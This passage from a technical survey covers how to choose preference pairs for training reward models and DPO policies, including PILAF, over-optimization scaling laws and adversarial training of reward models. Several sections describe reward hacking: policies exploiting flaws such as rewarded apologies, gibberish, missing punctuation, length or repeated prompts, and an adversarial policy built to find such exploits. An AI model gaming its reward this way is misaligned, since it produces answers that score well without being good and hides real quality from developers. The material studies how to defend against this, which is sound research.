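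The Tülu 3 recipe uses both sources. Its preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model consists of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, according to *RewardBench 2*. The answers come from a wide pool of models, including an early version of the model being trained. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, reports that one part of this data alone has answers from 24 models.

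### Learning to recognise the author

The main risk of a mixed pool is that the reward model learns which models usually win. Suppose raters prefer GPT-4's answer to Flan-T5's in 90% of pairs. A reward model that only recognised which model wrote each answer would rank 90% of held-out pairs correctly. It would be useless for training a policy, because the policy writes all the answers it would then have to compare. The policy might even raise its score by imitating GPT-4's style without giving better answers.

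Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by training a 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 random subsets of the data. Each pair was missing from five of the subsets, so they could compare how well the reward models ranked it with and without having seen it. On PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the two answers was one of the strongest predictors of the result. When a usually favoured model lost a comparison, the reward models did moderately worse if they had seen the pair and much worse if they hadn't. This suggests that the reward models associated certain models with good answers and memorised the exceptions.

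Some of this preference is legitimate, because the raters preferred the same models. A reward model that scored answers only on their quality would also tend to favour a strong model's answers. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that they found associations and didn't establish what causes the reward model's scores.

*One Bias After Another* measures the effect in five existing reward models. For each answer, the researchers calculated how likely a given language model was to write it, compared with nine others. They checked whether answers typical of that model received higher or lower rewards. Across 4,800 answers and ten language models, the average correlation was about 0.1 in size, or about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. An answer typical of a strong model may also be a good one, so these figures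 don't measure style alone.

Collecting every answer from one model removes the clue but doesn't prevent other shortcuts. In the single-model dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models had memorised something about the preferences of raters recruited in a later round. Reward models also tend to favour answers from the language model they were built from. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that this preference was slight but statistically significant, whichever preference data the reward models were trained on.

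A developer could keep much of the variety by having the same model write both answers in a pair and changing the model from prompt to prompt. *RewardBench 2* does this in its test of precise instructions, so that a difference in overall quality between two models doesn't decide the comparison. In training data, the identity of the model would no longer predict which answer wins, but some near-duplicates would return. DeltaQwen is at the opposite extreme. It always pairs answers from the same two models, which led to such a poor reward model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

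Ordinary held-out pairs won't reveal whether a reward model relies on recognising which model wrote an answer, because their answers come from the same models as the training answers. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out all the answers from certain models. A reward model that relies on recognising the writer should do noticeably worse on those answers.

### Weak policies learn more from other models

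Experiments with DPO suggest that the best source depends on how good the policy already is. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on that pair. The answers came either from the policy or from Qwen 2.5 72B, a much stronger model. For a Mistral model with little training beyond imitating example answers, the Qwen pairs worked much better than its own. The table gives results for two models that already had extensive instruction training. The AlpacaEval 2 score is a win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts.

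| Source of the pairs | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| The policy | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Short start from Qwen, rest from the policy | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

On-policy pairs have a modest advantage here, but its size depends on which model writes the off-policy answers. When Athene-70B wrote them, Gemma scored 57.2 on AlpacaEval 2, 11 points lower than with its own answers. With a smaller Gemma model of 2 billion parameters, the two sources were about equal.

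The last row of the table is the method that gives the paper its name. The strong model writes the first two to eight tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, and the policy finishes it. In one example, the prompt asks for a specific event. The policy declines to answer by itself, but if the strong model begins with "A few years ago", the policy describes one. For Gemma, the method raised the average reward of the answers from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of answers written entirely by Qwen. The answers were also almost as typical of the policy as those it writes alone.

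Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the length of the opening for their method but used published settings for the on-policy baseline, so some of the gain may come from tuning. They used a reward model to choose and grade the training pairs, so human raters might have picked different answers.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order matters in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three policies for two rounds each, using either the policy's own answers or UltraFeedback answers, which come from many models. The same simulated rater labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

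| First round, then second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been through instruction training, did best with its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr, which started from a version trained only to imitate examples, did best with other models' answers in the first round and its own in the second. Phi-2 barely improved with either, and its own answers made it slightly worse in the first round.

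One explanation is that when all of a weak policy's answers are poor, the preferred one is only the least bad, so the policy has no good example to learn from. After a round of training on better answers, its own samples become more useful. Sun and colleagues put more emphasis on variety, arguing that training needs diverse answers first and good ones later. But the weak Mistral policy also improved with answers from Qwen alone, so mixing answers from several models isn't essential.

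*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that too much on-policy training can cause instability and large drops in performance. The collapses in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which used fresh answers from the policy throughout, are consistent with this warning.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

All these results are for DPO policies. A developer who trains a separate reward model also has to choose which network to build it from. *RewardBench 2* used each of 17 reward models to train a copy of the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. It also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the original policy.

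The table leaves out three reward models with very low accuracy. Accuracy is the average score on RewardBench 2. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores aren't comparable. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | Accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (nine models) | Tülu, some with Skywork added | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
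| Tülu 3 8B (two models) | Skywork only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | Tülu, some with Skywork added | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct were the most accurate and the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they were the least useful for PPO. Training with one of them barely changed the policy's score. Training with a Tülu-based reward model, whose accuracy was only 49.8, brought the policy's score to 60.2.

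The difference in scores must come from the network each reward model started from, so this result isn't evidence for on-policy pairs. One of the Llama-based reward models was trained on exactly the same preference data as several of the Tülu-based ones, and its policy still scored about 4 points lower. Even the starting networks are fairly similar, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same base model.

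The second row is more relevant to the choice of pairs. These reward models had the right starting network but trained on the Skywork collection, which draws on existing preference datasets, and their policies scored 1 to 4 points lower than those in the first row. However, the Skywork data also uses different prompts, and *RewardBench 2* attributes the drop to them, so we can't tell from this comparison how much it matters who wrote the answers.

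Distribution shift could explain why the Llama-based reward models did well in one test and badly in the other. When picking from 16 samples, a reward model scores only answers that the starting policy would write. During PPO, the policy moves towards whatever scores highly, and may reach answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. A reward model built from the policy's own family might represent those answers better, but the study doesn't test this.

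### A well-trained policy repeats itself

On-policy pairs become less varied as training succeeds. Suppose there are four kinds of answer to a prompt, with rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the reference model writes each kind 25% of the time. The best policy multiplies each probability by exp(reward / β), as in the derivation of DPO. With β at 0.5, it writes the best kind of answer 97.7% of the time. The chance that two samples are of different kinds falls from 75% with the reference model to 4.5% with this policy.

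The table shows how often several ways of sampling would give the rater at least two kinds of answer to compare.

| How the pool is sampled | Chance of at least two kinds of answer |
|---|---|
| Two answers from the policy | 4.5% |
| Eight answers from the policy | 17% |
| Two answers from the policy at temperature 2 | 33% |
| One answer from the policy and one from the reference model | 75% |

Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy, but the number needed grows quickly as the alternatives become rare. In this example, about 30 samples would be needed for an even chance of seeing more than one kind. *RewardBench 2* saw a similar effect when choosing a model to write the 16 answers in its selection test. It rejected several stronger models because too many of the 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between.

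Raising the temperature flattens the policy's probabilities, so it chooses unlikely words more often. Its answers then contain both new ideas and mistakes it wouldn't normally make. With the combined answers in *InCo-DPO*, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 steadily widened the reward gap between the best and worst of five samples. The trained policy's win rate rose from 70.9% to 72.4% at 0.7, then fell to 70.6% at 0.8.

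Pairing the best sample with the worst makes the most of the variety among them. But this requires scoring the samples before the rater sees the pair, and the scores may come from the same reward model that the labels are supposed to correct. Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra samples levelled off at about five per prompt.

In the example, pairing the policy's answers with the reference model's restores the original variety, but many of the labels are predictable. The policy's answer almost always has a reward of 3, so it should win 88% of the time against a reference answer with a reward of 1 and 95% of the time against one with a reward of 0.

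### PILAF, step by step

Feng and colleagues propose a compromise called policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback, or PILAF. It uses two altered versions of the policy, one pushed further away from the reference model and one pulled back towards it. For each possible next word, the pushed version multiplies the policy's probability by

(policy's probability / reference model's probability)^β

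and the pulled version divides by the same amount. Both then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible words, and the policy gives the first a probability of 60% while the reference model gives it 40%. With β at 0.1, the pushed version gives it about 62% and the pulled version about 58%. The change is small for one word but adds up over a long answer.

PILAF then works as follows:

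1. For each prompt, toss a coin.
2. On heads, sample both answers from the ordinary policy.
3. On tails, sample one answer from the pushed version and one from the pulled version.
4. Have a rater label the pair, and train the policy on the labels with DPO.
5. Repeat with the updated policy.

PILAF requires no extra labels, but generating an answer with an altered version of the policy means running both the policy and the reference model, so a PILAF pair takes on average 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary pair.

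The reason for this particular mixture lies in how DPO learns from a label. On average, a pair changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(true chance that A wins) − (predicted chance that A wins)

To raise the true objective as fast as possible, the change should be in proportion to

(true reward gap) − (predicted reward gap)

When the predictions are nearly right, the first quantity is about p(1 − p) times the second. For a pair with a predicted gap of 2, p(1 − p) is 0.105, compared with 0.25 for a tie, so ordinary sampling underweights that pair by a factor of 2.4.

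PILAF corrects this by generating such pairs more often. In the exact version of the method, the chance of drawing a given pair is its ordinary chance multiplied by a number proportional to

2 + exp(gap) + exp(−gap)

The 2 comes from the ordinary pairs, and the two exponentials come from the altered versions, since either answer could be the one from the pushed version. The sum equals 1 / (p(1 − p)), so it cancels the unwanted factor. It is 9.5 for a gap of 2 and 4 for a tie, and the ratio between them is the missing factor of 2.4. Feng and colleagues prove that, apart from a small error, each DPO update then points in the direction that raises the true objective fastest.

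PILAF therefore favours pairs with larger predicted gaps than random sampling does, although the labels for those pairs are more predictable. Feng and colleagues show that this choice also makes the estimates most precise along the directions in which an error would most reduce the policy's performance, much like the criterion that Han, Goyal and Ma derived. Their proof assumes that the policy's parameters can represent the true reward exactly. The practical version departs from the theory by adjusting probabilities word by word and using a probability of one half where the exact method would calculate a different probability for each prompt.

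Feng and colleagues compared PILAF with three other ways of sampling, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a Skywork reward model as the simulated rater. Ordinary sampling takes two answers from the policy. Best-of-8 takes the two answers out of eight with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. Hybrid sampling pairs an answer from the policy with one from the reference model and uses a modified DPO loss. In the iterative setting, they labelled a full set of new pairs before a second round of training, while in the online setting they sampled and labelled new pairs at every step. The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, so higher is better.

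| Setting | Sampling | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |
| Online | Ordinary | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best-of-8 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Online | Hybrid | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
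| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(For hybrid sampling in the online setting, the paper prints an objective of −8.96, which doesn't match its own reward and KL figures. Hybrid sampling comes last either way.)

PILAF had the highest reward and the best objective value in both the iterative and online settings. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, which would save a similar share of the labels. In the online setting, its reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary sampling, but its policy had moved 28% less from the reference model. PILAF also recovered better when training began from a policy that had overfitted to old data.

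Feng and colleagues used the same reward model to supply the labels and grade the results. They report no repeat runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They explain how to extend PILAF to PPO but test it only with DPO. PILAF draws every answer from the policy, the reference model or a blend of the two. If both models would refuse to explain how to build a tattoo gun, PILAF will almost never produce an answer that complies, and the developer would still need another model to write one.

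## Do better-chosen pairs make the reward harder to exploit?

A selection rule can raise a reward model's average accuracy without fixing its worst mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can exploit this by apologising more, even when the apology doesn't help. Such mistakes still matter because some tasks can't be checked automatically. For this reason, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a preference reward model as the main reward for open-ended tasks.

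### Plotting two rewards against KL divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised against each smaller model and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

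As the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy increased, the learned reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, then fell behind, peaked and declined. A reward model is harder to exploit if the gold reward peaks at a higher value and at a larger divergence.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. For best-of-n, the divergence has a formula:

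KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b log d)

Here a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 under best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25, and falls back to zero at a divergence of 25. Halving b doubles the peak to 2.5 and moves it to a divergence of 25.

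Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to errors on answers unlike the labelled ones. Random noise in the scores would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the learned reward, but under their assumptions it would not make the gold reward fall. Its decline therefore suggests systematic errors, which better-chosen pairs might correct.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more labels raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, though they found no simple formula for the effect. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whether that loss was reached by adding parameters or labels. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

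*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Dropping the separate reward model, as these methods do, therefore doesn't eliminate overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for the number of labels. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

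√(the smaller of log M and K)

The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 labels. The peak gold reward rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of labels, even when random choices by the simulated rater flipped a third of the labels. At that rate, the last tenfold increase, from 30,000 labels to 300,000, brings only a third of the total improvement. The theory also implies that ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

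This is discouraging for a selection rule whose only benefit is to make each label as informative as several. But Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, and leave adaptive choice for future work. A rule that looks for the reward model's mistakes might do better than the formula implies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give some evidence that the source of the pairs matters, separately from how many there are. They ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they collected labels on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy from its original version. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the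 fourth round it stayed positive, even when the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 pairs. Both reward models had the same number of labels, so the improvement came from labelling answers written by an optimised policy.

Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked better still, but that reward model had four times as many labels. Gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization.

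### How 95% accuracy can lose to 90%

Average accuracy counts every held-out pair equally, but optimisation concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. For example, suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and two reward models rank them.

The first model ranks the worst 2.5% of answers above all the others, perhaps because they repeat a phrase it scores too highly, but otherwise ranks everything correctly. It gets a pair wrong only when exactly one of the two answers is in that group. This happens 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 4.9% of the time, so its accuracy is about 95%.

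The other model makes many small mistakes. It puts each answer in the correct tenth of the range, but ranks the answers within each tenth in reverse order. Two random answers fall in the same tenth 10% of the time, so its accuracy is 90%.

The table gives the average true quality of the answer each model picks from n samples.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Quality with the 95% model | Quality with the 90% model |
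|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 73 | 79 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 63 | 92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 21 | 92 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2 | 90 |

There is an 80% chance that 64 samples include at least one of the overrated answers, and whenever they do, the 95% model picks one. The 90% model rarely picks the best answer, but it almost always picks one from the top tenth.

Rarer mistakes in the reward model are harder to notice and just as harmful under enough optimization. If one answer in 1,000 triggers the error, the reward model still ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will be a bad answer 63% of the time.

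Reinforcement learning can also make a rare answer common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The least acceptable one makes up 2% of the starting policy's output but has the highest learned reward, while the best acceptable one makes up 49%. Under the formula behind DPO, the optimal policy gives the bad answer more often than the good one once the bad answer's reward is higher by 3.2β. If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.32 is enough.

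Experiments with real reward models also show that accuracy is a limited guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the trained policy, and policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform quite differently. This can be consistent with the evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal loss are equally robust. Their reward models differed in size and number of labels, but all the pairs came from the same source. Changing how the pairs are chosen can change which mistakes the reward model makes without changing how many it makes.

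### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Accuracy also depends on which models wrote the test answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on the same UltraFeedback prompts but varied where the answers came from. Some prompts had two answers from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest kept their UltraFeedback answers, written by other models. An existing reward model labelled every pair and also served as the true reward.

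| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the reward model in the last row. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on those answers but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Using other models' answers for a quarter of the prompts, as in the second row, may be a good compromise. It lowered accuracy on the policy's answers by only 0.4 points and raised accuracy on the other models' answers by 10 points.

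Reward variance, in the last column, measures how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the policy's answers to one prompt. (Razin and colleagues put all the models on a common scale first.) Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely, so if nearly all the answers score the same, the policy gets almost no direction. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

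1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

so an eightfold cut in variance doubles this minimum.

They confirmed the effect with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all the policy's answers similar scores. The policy improved much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. Across six reward models, including this artificial one, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's answers was −0.28, partly because of the artificial model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

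Higher variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model is accurate. In a second experiment, an inaccurate 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not in true reward. High variance therefore doesn't protect against exploitation. Low variance does explain why a policy can fail to improve even when the reward model ranks its answers correctly. On-policy pairs doubled the variance in the table, which is another reason to include them. Variance doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice for it.

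### Searching for the answers that fool the reward model

Random pairs, and most selection rules, wait for a bad high-scoring answer to turn up in the candidate pool. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for such answers directly with a method they call Adv-RM:

1. Use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy. It earns a high reward for answers that the target reward model scores above the average ordinary answer and that another reward model scores very low.
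2. Keep only the answers on which the two reward models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
3. Pair each of these with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as the winner.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way, and stop when the search no longer succeeds.

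In their experiments, step 5 took two rounds.

They first tested the attack with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it almost two standard deviations below average. Every attack on the test prompts succeeded. They also trained an ordinary policy three times longer than was best, and its answers met this standard only 1.3% of the time. Most of its answers were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. So waiting for a policy to over-optimize can be a slow way to collect clear exploits.

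The attack also worked on leading public reward models. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. Four human judges, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for these models, respectively.

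Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies on the repaired reward models. In the test with real preference data, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so most of the benefit would not have been visible from accuracy alone. In the test with a gold model, the best gold reward reached during training improved only slightly, and the main gain was a smaller decline afterwards.

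The method labels the added pairs automatically by assuming that the ordinary answer is better. The human judges checked only a sample of attacks on the public models. On two of those models, they disagreed with that assumption for about a fifth of the attacks they checked, so automatic labels could sometimes teach the reward model something false. Paying people to label 1,000 such pairs would cost about $1,000 at Lambert's lower price, which seems modest for comparisons chosen to expose serious errors. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test human labelling of these pairs.

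The search also misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. The full procedure takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers resemble one another.

Their results also help explain why selecting pairs by uncertainty often works poorly. On ordinary answers, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05). On the adversarial answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement seems to predict quality mainly when it is extreme, which is rare in a pool of ordinary samples.

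*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's own best-of-n choices instead of an adversarial policy. Training lowers the scores of those choices relative to ordinary answers, while a second term in the loss keeps the reward model consistent with the existing labels. An answer keeps a high score only if the labels support it. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the adjusted model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. The method needs no new labels, but without them the reward model can't learn that an answer unlike any in the data is good.

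### Training on damaged copies

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid the search by damaging existing answers. They add typing errors, swap words or insert an unrelated sentence, and penalise the reward model if the damaged copy scores higher than the original. This works like a comparison in which the copy is labelled as no better than the original. Their combined method also makes small changes to the network's internal representation of each word.

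To test a 3-billion-parameter reward model, they repeatedly edited a rejected answer, stopping when it scored higher than the preferred one or after 512 steps. An inserted sentence counted as a successful attack if it raised the score of a good answer. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and simple word changes | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
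| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Training against one type of attack mostly helped against that type. Training only on typing errors and simple word changes cut that attack's success rate to 67%, but reduced the success rate of inserted sentences only to 1.8%. Average accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.9% with the combined method.

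Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with larger reward models, which had 8 billion parameters. A language model compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a weak KL penalty, the policy from the combined method won 46.3% of comparisons and the policy from ordinary training won 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies from the combined method also moved less from their starting point.

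The researchers also tried a stronger version of the training. The resulting reward model fitted held-out labels worse than the ordinary one, but its policy still won more comparisons. This is the same situation as in the 95% and 90% example, but with real models. The evidence is less direct than a gold-reward curve because the judge may share some of the reward model's weaknesses. As with Adv-RM, the researchers collected no new human labels.

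### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A developer who suspects that the reward depends on a false cue can edit an answer so that only that cue changes. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as typical cues. Ideally, the reward stays the same after the edit, a property that *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) calls counterfactual invariance.

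Two answers that say the same thing at different lengths can reveal a false weight on length, even though they look like near-duplicates and raters may have no preference between them. Suppose a reward model has learned a weight of 0.5 on length when the correct weight is 0. If the two answers differ by 2 on this feature, their predicted gap is 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose the longer one 73% of the time, but they actually split evenly. Each label provides 0.25 × 2² = 1 unit of information about the weight, so 100 labels give a standard error of 0.1, which puts the learned weight five standard errors from the correct one.

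Ordinary pairs correct the weight on length more slowly, because longer answers also tend to contain more information. If the differences in length and information have a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs about five times as many labels to get the same precision as with uncorrelated differences. A D-optimal rule would give the edited pair a high score, but it can only select pairs that are already in the pool.

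Someone therefore has to write the pairs, and a language model can do it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes two kinds. In the first, the answers differ mainly in a quality that should matter, such as accuracy, and the edit determines which answer is labeled better. The earlier pair whose answers differ only in the South African president's name would be an example. The last-layer formula can undervalue that pair.

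The other kind of pair carries a tie label. The paper takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question that neither one answers. If the reward model still prefers the one with bullet points, training on the tie label teaches it that bullet points count only when the content is relevant. These pairs are necessary because editing one quality often unintentionally changes another. For example, improving an answer's accuracy may also make it longer, and without the ties the reward model could learn to reward length instead.

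*DynaCF* (2026) looks for the pairs that need such treatment by rewriting the preferred answer with different formatting, length or tone, then measuring how far the reward gap moves and whether the rejected answer now scores higher. Because the content stays the same, a large change means the reward model was relying on style.

Developers can benefit from measuring how a cue affects the reward before trying to correct it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that its baseline reward models clearly preferred shorter answers in mathematical reasoning, although most discussion of length bias assumes that reward models favour long ones. Adding pairs to discourage length would have made that bias worse.

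The evidence that these pairs reduce exploitation is mixed. The inserted sentences in Tamber and colleagues' study are close to a one-attribute edit, and training on them nearly eliminated the weakness. Training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores lowered the success rate of the same attack only from 2.3% to 2.2%. A paraphrase changes many small things at once and may not change the cue that an attack uses.

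Correcting one cue can also leave the policy free to exploit others. When *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective, over-optimization didn't decrease and may have worsened. That experiment changed the objective, not the pairs, but edited pairs that cover only length could have the same result.

### Which selection rules have faced this test?

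Most selection rules have not made the reward harder to exploit. The table lists what each study measured after optimisation against the learned reward or, for DPO, directly against the preferences.

| Way of choosing pairs | Study | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, different numbers of labels | Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues | Full gold-reward curve |
| New pairs from the latest policy | Wolf and colleagues | Full gold-reward curve |
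| Different shares of on-policy pairs | Razin and colleagues | True reward during training |
| Search for exploits | Bukharin and colleagues | Attack success; gold reward during training |
| Damaged copies | Tamber and colleagues | Attack success; KL divergence; win rate |
| PILAF | Feng and colleagues | True reward and KL divergence under DPO |
| D-optimal, entropy, largest gap, BALD and others | Shen and colleagues | True reward of the best of 500 |
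| Double Thompson sampling, infomax | *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | Win rate of the best of 100 |
| Greedy rule for undecided pairs | Zhao and Jun | Graded quality of the best of 8 |
| Variance across heads | Asghari and colleagues | Win rate of the trained policy |
| DRTS, DeltaUCB and other rules | *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Benchmark scores of policies trained without the reward model |

Each best-of-n result gives one point on the curve. Choosing the best of 8, 100 or 500 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.2, 3.6 or 5.2. The D-optimal rules therefore did well under fairly strong selection, which is better evidence than accuracy alone. But a single point can't show whether the true reward was still rising or had already peaked, and reinforcement learning often reaches much higher divergences. Win rates have a similar weakness, since they can rise while a policy collapses, as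 in *Random Is Hard to Beat*.

The earlier example suggests that the rules could rank differently here. With 16 answers per prompt, a third of the pools contain at least one overrated answer, but a random pair includes one only 5% of the time. A rule based on variance across heads would miss these answers if every head confidently overrates them. Double Thompson sampling picks the answers the heads score highest, so it would show the rater an overrated answer whenever the pool contained one, usually next to a much better answer. The rater's choice would then contradict the reward model where it is most wrong. DRTS and DeltaUCB would also pick the overrated answer, but they would pair it with the lowest-scoring one, which is nearly as bad, so the label would correct the reward model less.

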